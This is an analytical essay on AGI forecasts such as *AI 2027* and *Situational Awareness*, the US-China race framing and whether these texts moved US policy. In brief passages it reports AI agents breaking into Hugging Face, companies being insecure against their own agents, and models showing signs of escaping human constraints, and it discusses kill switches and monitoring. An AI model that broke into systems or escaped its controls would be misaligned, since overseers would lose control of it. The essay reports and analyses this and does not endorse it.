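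METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It used a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which fits a simple calculation:

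1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt afraid, sad and angry.

The 1.9 depends on METR's assumptions about how hard the test questions were. When METR changed them, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR stressed that the 80% was a guess. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but left the evidence out of the public version of its report.

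Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. A projection from Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. Another, from employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work, gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

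Other close observers thought the team had moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely agreed with METR's findings at first but became uncomfortable with how people used them. He pointed out that METR had measured progress towards automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon do that work, but they expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay the next step, and METR's report has no evidence about whether it will. He also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly by using more computing power for experiments.

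The new forecast soon reached the defence press. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in Defense One, a news site about the US military, that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" makes this more careful than the 2025 headlines. But the milestone the forecasters thought likely in 2027 was an AI that takes over AI research, and they gave AGI only about even odds of arriving by the end of that year.

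It is too early to judge what effect the revision had in government. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. He abandoned that date within six weeks, so anyone who relies on the hearing record has an outdated forecast. Unlike *AI 2027*, the November post also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which gives officials who oppose a pause a reason to distrust its forecast.

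### How the predictions have held up

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but *AI 2027* also makes many predictions about 2025 and 2026. By early 2026 its authors thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story. In August they raised this to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo's best guess was 75%, which would mean an automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would delay it to early 2028.

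The August assessment, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also compared particular events with the story:

| In the story by mid-2026 | What the authors found |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding | Very close to what happened |
| China merges its AI projects and puts a high priority on computing power | Apparently has not happened |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About right; one combined benchmark suggests four months, probably an underestimate |
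| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Anthropic and OpenAI probably fall short, because they are not secure against their own AI agents |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | The survey they had chosen shows no increase; their biggest error |

The scenario's predictions about technology were more accurate than its predictions about politics. The failed prediction about China matters most for readers in government, because the story's arms race depends on it.

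The overall percentages deserve some suspicion because the authors chose the measures and assessed their own predictions. In August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so their two assessments are not directly comparable. They also wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey of public attention, since AI seemed more prominent to them than the survey showed. They may be right, but people are less likely to look for faults in a measure when it gives a good result.

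The blog Second Thoughts made a stronger objection to the 65%. It pointed out that the figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. By the team's own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the story had predicted, compared with 80% for the leading companies' revenue. The team later explained that the speedup looked so poor partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

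In November, the same authors concluded from METR's report that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than a year earlier, this measure had been one of the scenario's worst results. Real progress may have jumped, but such a large swing also suggests that the speedup is very hard to measure. Benchmark scores are easier to check, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about timelines, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of real ability.

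Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to score because it gives no probabilities. His date for AGI, 2027, has not passed. If the November forecast is right, his will be too, at least on his narrower definition of AGI as AI that can do an AI researcher's job. He also expected automated researchers to speed up progress tenfold. METR estimates a speedup of about twofold at Anthropic, but people still do part of the research there, so this doesn't yet test his claim. His forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 looks worse, because at the end of 2026 private companies still run the leading American projects.

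### The choice of title

The team surveyed its members before choosing the title. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", to follow his successful 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He later said that, in hindsight, only one of his top three, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. The web address proposed for that title also included 2027.

A year in the title has advantages. It is short, shows a busy person that the subject is urgent, and commits the authors to a claim that people can check. A vaguer title might have attracted fewer readers, and perhaps a vice president would not have read the paper. Moving the date to 2029 would only have postponed the problem, because people would have treated that year as a deadline too.

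A forecast is easier to revise than a title. When the authors' medians moved from 2028 to 2030, readers who knew only the title thought they had abandoned a claim that they had in fact never made. Good forecasters should expect to move their dates in both directions as evidence comes in, and one who only ever moves them later is probably biased. By that standard the authors' record is good, although the size of the swings suggests that their medians deserve less attention than the wide ranges around them.

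An official who follows the headlines would have read that AI would dominate in 2027, then that an expert had delayed it, and then that it might come next year after all. They could reasonably conclude that the forecasters don't know the year, and the authors had said much the same from the start. That uncertainty doesn't show that AGI is far away, though Krishnan treated it that way in 2025. Even when Kokotajlo's forecasts put AGI furthest away, in January 2026, they gave it about a 50% chance of arriving within five years.

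## How warnings about AI became arguments for a race with China

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China partly so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment without falling behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story in which racing China ends with nearly everyone dead. Some readers reduced both texts to the same message, that America has to win, and both were easy to simplify in this way.

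### What the texts say about China

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind in 2024 but expected it to catch up by building faster and stealing American algorithms. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, and American companies guarded their algorithms so badly that Chinese spies could take them.

He argues that a large lead would make AI safer by giving America time to make superhuman systems trustworthy, which might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to delay that long, but a two-month lead would be too short. Once America was clearly going to win, Washington would offer China a deal, including a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

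Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful" because both sides would be tempted to cheat. The superpowers were able to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a secret programme could win the race, and each side would fear that the other had one.

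In *AI 2027*, the rivalry with China drives the plot. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, wants to win what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "twin arms races", against China and against its American competitors. In the better ending, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, and OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the resulting superintelligence obeys senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". China's AI is misaligned but weaker, because China has fewer chips.

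America stays ahead of China even in the ending of *AI 2027* where it slows down. A reader who already wants a lead over China can conclude that the lead allowed America to slow down, which is Aschenbrenner's argument. Competition between American companies complicates that argument, because a company whose American rival is three months behind can't use a two-year lead over China to slow down unless the government can restrain both companies. Aschenbrenner's government project and the merger in *AI 2027* would both deal with this problem.

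Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is mostly about what could go right, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. Amodei later described it, in "The Adolescence of Technology", as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. The 2024 essay also contains a plan for China, which Amodei called the "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military strengthened by AI.

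Anthropic, Amodei's company, updated the plan in *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other it doesn't, and China catches up or pulls ahead. Anthropic thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Like Aschenbrenner, it argues that a close contest would push companies to release models without enough testing, and that safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but later calls the contest "in large part a race for compute". The restrictions it recommends would also hold back some of its competitors.

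The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole strategy goes against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. He reports that some people privately call it "crush China". In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the winner is supposed to do next. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but it was never going to take the steps needed to keep others from getting them. Gwern considers it unserious to answer that the AGIs will think of something. Aschenbrenner does have an answer, the deal with a defeated China, but it depends on China accepting permanent inferiority without a fight, and he himself worries that a losing side might attack.

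### What readers took from them

In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, Hanania placed Aschenbrenner about midway between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible. He thought the unusual contribution of Aschenbrenner's essay was its geopolitics, above all the claim that America is in a race with China. Transformer's shorter summary mentions the Chinese Communist Party, the survival of the free world and a trillion-dollar building programme, but not the plan to use America's lead to work on safety.

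Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed more about its lesson. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed much of the plot in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) but took the lesson it was probably meant to teach. He summarised the racing branch as the one where everyone dies because America cares too much about beating China. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange with a reader who defends the scenario, the blogger SE Gyges argues that most people took the opposite lesson and read it as a warning about competition with China.

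Gyges blames the way the story is told. Only American AI turns out safe in it, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal. The story also contains far more thriller material about the arms race than argument about safety. A defender of the story replied that China's AI is dangerous in it because nobody aligned it, and that it would be just as dangerous if China had won. That fairly describes the reasoning behind the story, but readers have to infer it, whereas the plot shows the theft of the model directly.

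Scott Aaronson had warned that Washington's accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, would use Aschenbrenner's essay whatever its author believed. They would need only the half about winning, and could leave out the idea of using up a lead for the sake of safety, which is harder to win support for.

People did later use the race as a reason for less regulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, and gave beating China as a reason to let companies train on copyrighted work. But neither Sacks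 nor OpenAI needed Aschenbrenner's essay to make this argument. Aaronson was right about how accelerationists would argue, though there is little sign that they got the argument from the essay.

### How a prediction of a race could cause one

Scholars of international relations use the word securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional state measures seem justified. Critics of Aschenbrenner have applied the idea to his essay, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

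1. Whether people treat something as a threat to national survival depends partly on how others present it.
2. Aschenbrenner presents superintelligence mainly as a weapon that China might get first, so the thing to protect is America and its allies, not humanity.
3. Leaders who accept this will see speed and secrecy as necessary, and restraint as dangerous.
4. Chinese leaders will notice and respond in kind.
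5. The two countries will then be in the race that he described as unavoidable, with less time for safety than they would otherwise have had.

The claim about presentation is easy to support. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorists do, but only terrorism led to a new cabinet department. The description of Aschenbrenner is mostly fair. He does warn repeatedly of self-destruction, but he thinks the greatest danger from AGI is new weapons of mass death, so he cares a great deal about who gets AGI first.

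The Cold War offers evidence both for and against the idea that national security rules out restraint. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed because neither it nor the Soviet Union trusted the other enough to go first. In the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. But in 1968 the two countries agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though few things mattered more to national security than these weapons.

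A weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan is that the government must believe for several years that its survival depends on its lead over China, and then give up part of that lead at the most frightening moment. He doesn't explain who would persuade the government to do this.

The claim that China will respond in kind has the least evidence. Transformer reports that American officials released their AI Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance", during a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is one person's remark, and it concerns an official plan rather than an essay. Hanania's title suggests that Aschenbrenner might wake China up, but nobody has shown that a Chinese leader acted because of anything he wrote.

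*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos that treat AI's future as settled. They come from a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants to accelerate AI development, and researchers who study present-day harms. The paper concludes that all three narrow the range of policies that seem possible. Because it analyses wording, it can't show that any government considered fewer options.

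### Whether China is in the same race

Transformer collects evidence that China had not been racing towards superintelligence all along. If it had been, American essays could hardly have started the race. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are technologies that countries adopt more than weapons that one country gets first. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. *AI 2027* had predicted such an effort, but its authors found in August 2026 that it apparently hadn't happened.

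According to Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told Douthat that the contest is hard to call a race because the two countries have such different aims. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin went further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he said it was "complete BS" to believe that China would not slow down if America did.

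China may be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A country in that position might sensibly put AI into factories now and pursue AGI later, and its published plans would look the same as those of a country with no interest in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

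Signs of change appeared in 2026. China's five-year plan, released in March, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious but at least mentions the goal. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

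Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a race can both cite the *Qiushi* essay. A party that fears AI itself has a reason to accept limits on it, as treaty supporters have hoped. But Aschenbrenner expected that once Beijing took superintelligence seriously, it would also see the military stakes. How China uses its computing power will be better evidence than what its journals publish.

The main reply to the securitisation critique is that the rivalry is much older than these essays. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence circles took notice at once. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would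 mean falling behind Chinese companies. The chip controls of October 2022 came 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

Some reasons to compete have nothing to do with superintelligence. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, told the Carnegie Endowment that if Chinese AI dominated world markets, it would carry the Communist Party's values with it. He thought China was best placed to beat America in robotics and manufacturing, where adoption matters most.

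The essays therefore can't have started the rivalry. They could have changed what people thought the two countries were competing for, from market share and military equipment to a single decisive invention. That would matter because rivals can share a market but not a decisive advantage. But even this idea was already circulating in the Biden administration after ChatGPT came out, well before June 2024.

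### The dispute over Vance's answer

When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Gyges concluded from this answer that if *AI 2027* was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, rather than see it only as something that could hurt America in an arms race, it had "failed completely".

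One reply to Gyges called this uncharitable. Policymakers in Washington had spent more than a decade thinking about competition with China, and they usually responded to any new technology by trying to develop it first. By that standard, a vice president who didn't immediately reject slowing down had moved a long way. He had also asked a reasonable question, since a pause that only one side observes could be worse than none. The counterargument is that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China, so a story that leads them to that choice won't persuade them to pause.

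Both sides give the scenario too much credit or blame for the conversation. Douthat raised the idea of a pause, and Vance could have given the same answer without having read the scenario.

Knowing what Vance thought before *AI 2027* came out would help to settle the matter. His February 2025 speech in Paris was about opportunity, not safety, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, treats it as the start of the administration's turn towards speed. So his reluctance to slow down was older than *AI 2027*. His "I don't know" sounds more cautious than the speech, but an answer to a friendly columnist is hard to compare with a prepared address to foreign governments. A private remark about pausing, made before April 2025, would be a much better baseline.

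His later behaviour would help too. If he or his staff asked whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese project, the scenario's defenders would have a good case, because only someone considering a mutual pause needs to know that. If he instead cited the stolen model as a reason to remove safety rules, Gyges would have a good case. Neither is publicly known to have happened.

An experiment with congressional staffers could test the wider claim about readers by measuring whether the scenario changed the staffers' views on a pause by America alone and on a pause that both countries could verify. If Gyges is right, the scenario would increase support for racing, or at least not increase support for either pause. If it increased support for the verifiable pause, the defenders would be right about readers in general, though not necessarily about Vance.

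### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered Vance's question about China in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The project announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that many plans for AI sound sensible until someone writes down what would happen year by year, and then turn out to be unworkable or to have problems that nobody had noticed. His team calls this method "scenario scrutiny", and he compared it to war games. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the American side placed the American fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming, but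 the Americans did know and won in much the same way.

In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead at full speed, which is the default |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes |
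| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both sides can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead is closest to Plan C, but he hoped for a two-year lead, and Kokotajlo estimated the current one at about six months. The chip controls Anthropic supports resemble the mildest version of Plan B.

The team recommends Plan A, under which governments would track the supply of new AI chips and send them all to secure data centres, with inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland. Some centres would only answer customers' questions. Their chips would have connections too slow for efficient training, and the conversations would stay as private as they are today. Other centres would train new models, and everything the researchers did there would be public. Inspectors could then see whether anyone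 was breaking the rules, outside scientists could look for signs of misalignment, and companies in other countries could catch up. The team wants them to catch up because it ranks concentration of power just behind loss of control among the dangers of superintelligence.

If the agreement collapsed after several years of building, the race would restart with far more chips. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast:

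√10 ≈ 3.2 and √100 = 10

A final step to superintelligence that would once have taken a year might then take five weeks. The new data centres would therefore have kill switches that either country could use. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could easily seize the other's centres, so the owner would destroy them before that happened. These measures are meant to give frightened governments an alternative to firing missiles at each other.

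Under Plan A, AI keeps improving through the 2030s, and Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy still roughly doubles every year. They also describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so they didn't count its slowdown as a happy ending.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can't settle a disagreement about power. Plan A would appeal to Beijing because it gives Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept, and if it kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. The scenario can't answer this objection, because it assumes that the government follows its recommendations. Writing the story year by year tests what would happen after the two countries signed an agreement,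 but not whether they would sign one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hopes war games will follow, with someone assigned to break the plan.

Other readers thought Plan A was too permissive. One commenter under the announcement feared that if everyone published their research, somebody would find an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, where no inspector would see it. A reply defended openness, arguing that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A staff member at Lightcone, which had worked on the project for months, said they had seen better plans, but none of those had been written up in such detail.

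Kokotajlo told Axios at the launch that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. By August he was a little more hopeful. About 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI down and coordinate this internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly accepted it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for a full-speed race from 30% to 20%.

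He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, because he had come to think that strong American rules would probably come first and make a deal easier. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more basic criticism, that the team keeps strengthening the race narrative by writing about it. Ngo would rather deny that there is a race to win, because he thinks whoever gets there first will lose control of the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the team writes about the race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, and it wants to show them a way out. But he conceded that "maybe he's right about that".

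## What changed in policy and what caused it

Ngo fears that AI scenarios feed the race with China, and Kokotajlo hopes that they show a way out of it. Both assume that the scenarios affect what governments do. A policy change that follows a scenario's publication isn't enough to prove this, because officials read and hear hundreds of other things in the months before any decision.

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case, where nobody can rerun history without the document. The researcher works out what evidence would exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful tests. A "hoop test" checks a fact that must be true if the explanation is right, such as that the essay existed before the official acted. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing proves little, because many wrong explanations pass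 too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were right, such as a draft order with sentences copied from the essay. Finding one nearly settles the question, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against the explanation, since most drafts never become public.

The strength of any piece of evidence depends on how likely it is under each explanation:

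odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the text mattered ÷ chance of it if the text didn't matter)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance an essay led a commission to propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The phrase might appear in 90% of cases if the essay mattered and in 60% if it didn't, because people used it before the essay came out. Seeing the phrase then raises the probability only to 60%. A memo in which the proposer recommends the essay to colleagues might become public in 20% of cases if the essay mattered and in 1% if it didn't. Finding that memo would raise the probability to 95%, but not finding it would lower it only to about 45%. Most of the public evidence about *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* is more like the phrase than the memo.

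### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved it. The report makes 32 recommendations, and the first of the ten they considered most important is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

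Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

Aschenbrenner's essay came out early enough to have influenced the recommendation, so it passes the simplest hoop test. He published it on 4 June, and the commissioners' report is current to 11 October, so they had four months to read it. But the chapter that contains the recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on a hearing that predates the essay. The transcript, the commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), is dated 1 February, so no witness can have cited the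 essay. The recommendation has no endnote, and the report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it, so it gives no source for the idea. A citation of Aschenbrenner elsewhere in the notes would show that the staff knew his essay, but not that it inspired the proposal.

The commissioner Michael Kuiken has said that the idea was his. He told Axios (2025) that "when I put this idea on the table", he argued that his colleagues should assume China could surprise them at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. He mentioned no essay and didn't say when the conversation took place. The date matters because Aschenbrenner's essay can't have inspired the proposal if Kuiken made it before 4 June.

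Kuiken's reasons for wanting the United States to be first resemble Aschenbrenner's, but he described contracts with private companies rather than a government takeover, and left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. The recommendation could have come from someone who read the essay and kept the idea of a race but dropped the idea of using a lead for safety, or from someone who had never read it.

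Kuiken could also have got the idea elsewhere, since people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who held closed forums on AI with company heads in late 2023. The essay might still have helped him win the vote by making AGI sound less strange to the other 11 commissioners than it would have a year or two earlier. They could say whether anyone brought up the essay.

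The government did little with the recommendation. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report, and Congress was busy with the budget. Kuiken's colleague Randall Schriver thought DeepSeek's new model had come at a helpful time, but he was talking about export controls, not the AGI programme. That November Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in the order, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI. Nobody has shown that the essay inspired the commissioners' proposal. Even if it did, the essay seems to have led to action only if a recommendation counts as action when no AGI programme follows.

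### Vance before and after Mythos

In Paris in February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

If the scenario changed his mind about policy, some sign of it should appear after the spring of 2025, but the administration went on much as before. In June it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The AI Action Plan followed in July. It was mainly a plan for winning the AI race, but it also gave the renamed centre the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks and called for research on how to interpret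 and control AI. The scenario isn't needed to explain those passages, because the Biden administration had created the centre to do that kind of testing.

When White House advisers asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI, Vance acted as a go-between with Trump allies who opposed the idea, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report by Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026).

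Anthropic's Mythos model was the first thing that visibly changed Vance's tone. It could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and it reportedly found some in the Linux kernel and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After a White House briefing on Mythos, Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call in April 2026 that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He said that local governments weren't equipped to handle the attacks and that "we all need to work together on this". Ramkumar and colleagues report that the briefing helped spark his concern.

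Accounts of the call differ on when it took place and who took part. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC, puts it a week before the release and lists the heads of two cybersecurity companies among the participants. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* lists Elon Musk and puts the call in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which must have been after the release. There may have been two calls. If one did come before the release, the public alarm about Mythos can't have prompted it.

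The administration then revived an idea its officials had mocked. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring companies to test new models for safety and share the results. The White House now considered a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's centre early access to theirs. The White House also asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no legal power to insist. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

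Some officials thought this was an overreaction. David Sacks, who had led the hands-off policy, said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, angered allies who wanted less regulation by comparing the expected review to the approval of new drugs.

By September Vance sounded uneasy about AI but opposed most proposals for controlling it. He had told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make life-and-death decisions. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reports that he was disturbed by a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". But when AI companies called for regulation and slower development that month, he said their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance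 rejects calls to slow AI development*. He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris 19 months earlier.

Two weeks later, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance said that many Americans imagine killer robots seizing nuclear weapons and that this is "just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). He thought hacking was the most obvious danger so far, and he wanted to try competition and existing product liability law before "a massive new regulatory regime".

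He used the administration's new term, "super intelligence", while dismissing the danger most associated with it. The companies he was meeting also favour the term, so his using it is poor evidence that he was thinking of *AI 2027*.

### The text, the model or politics

The scenario, Mythos and political advantage would each have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
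|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* changed his mind | A shift in 2025, and concern about AI escaping control or automating research | No visible shift for almost a year, then concern about hacking |
| Mythos changed it | A shift soon after the briefing, and measures aimed at models that can hack | Both |
| Politics changed it | Shifts in public remarks, with a different emphasis for each audience | Fits his remarks from September onwards, but not the April call |

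Mythos best explains what changed in April. As a further check, reading *AI 2027* doesn't seem to predict which of Vance's colleagues took the model seriously. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has never said publicly that he read it. But he joined the call, warned bank executives about Mythos, and on 17 April sat in on a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios described the meeting as a possible thaw in relations, since the government was still fighting Anthropic in court. Krishnan knew of *AI 2027* and had complained about it.

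The scenario may have prepared Vance to understand the briefing, which is a weaker claim but harder to dismiss. He had told Douthat in May 2025 that people might soon be unable to count on their bank accounts being safe, and banks were among his worries again in April 2026. The briefer would know more from the questions Vance asked. The scenario was probably on his mind if he asked whether Mythos could deceive its testers or speed up Anthropic's research, and probably wasn't if he asked only about water plants.

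Mythos doesn't explain why he resisted new rules in September, because the danger had grown by his own measure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" strategy.

Politics explains this better. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that Trump defended his hands-off policy on 22 September by citing China. A vice president can't easily contradict that. Gold (2026) wrote in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that technology executives visiting Washington the following week were more likely to be celebrated than reprimanded.

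Voters pulled the other way, and Platformer noted in the spring that anger about data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. Galbraith's column *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) described Vance's half-sceptical manner as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. His later remarks fit that reading. At Samford University, just after the midterm elections, he spoke about wealth inequality as well as AI, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*. Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026) reported his warning that AI could in effect make Americans hired slaves in their own country. In Rome he had feared enslavement to AI controlled by China, but by December he was describing an economic danger at home.

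Ambition is a weaker explanation for the April call, because Vance was talking to executives in private. But someone described the call to reporters in a way that made him look responsible. A politician who expects a leak may speak with the public in mind even in private.

### Congress and the Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two researchers still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

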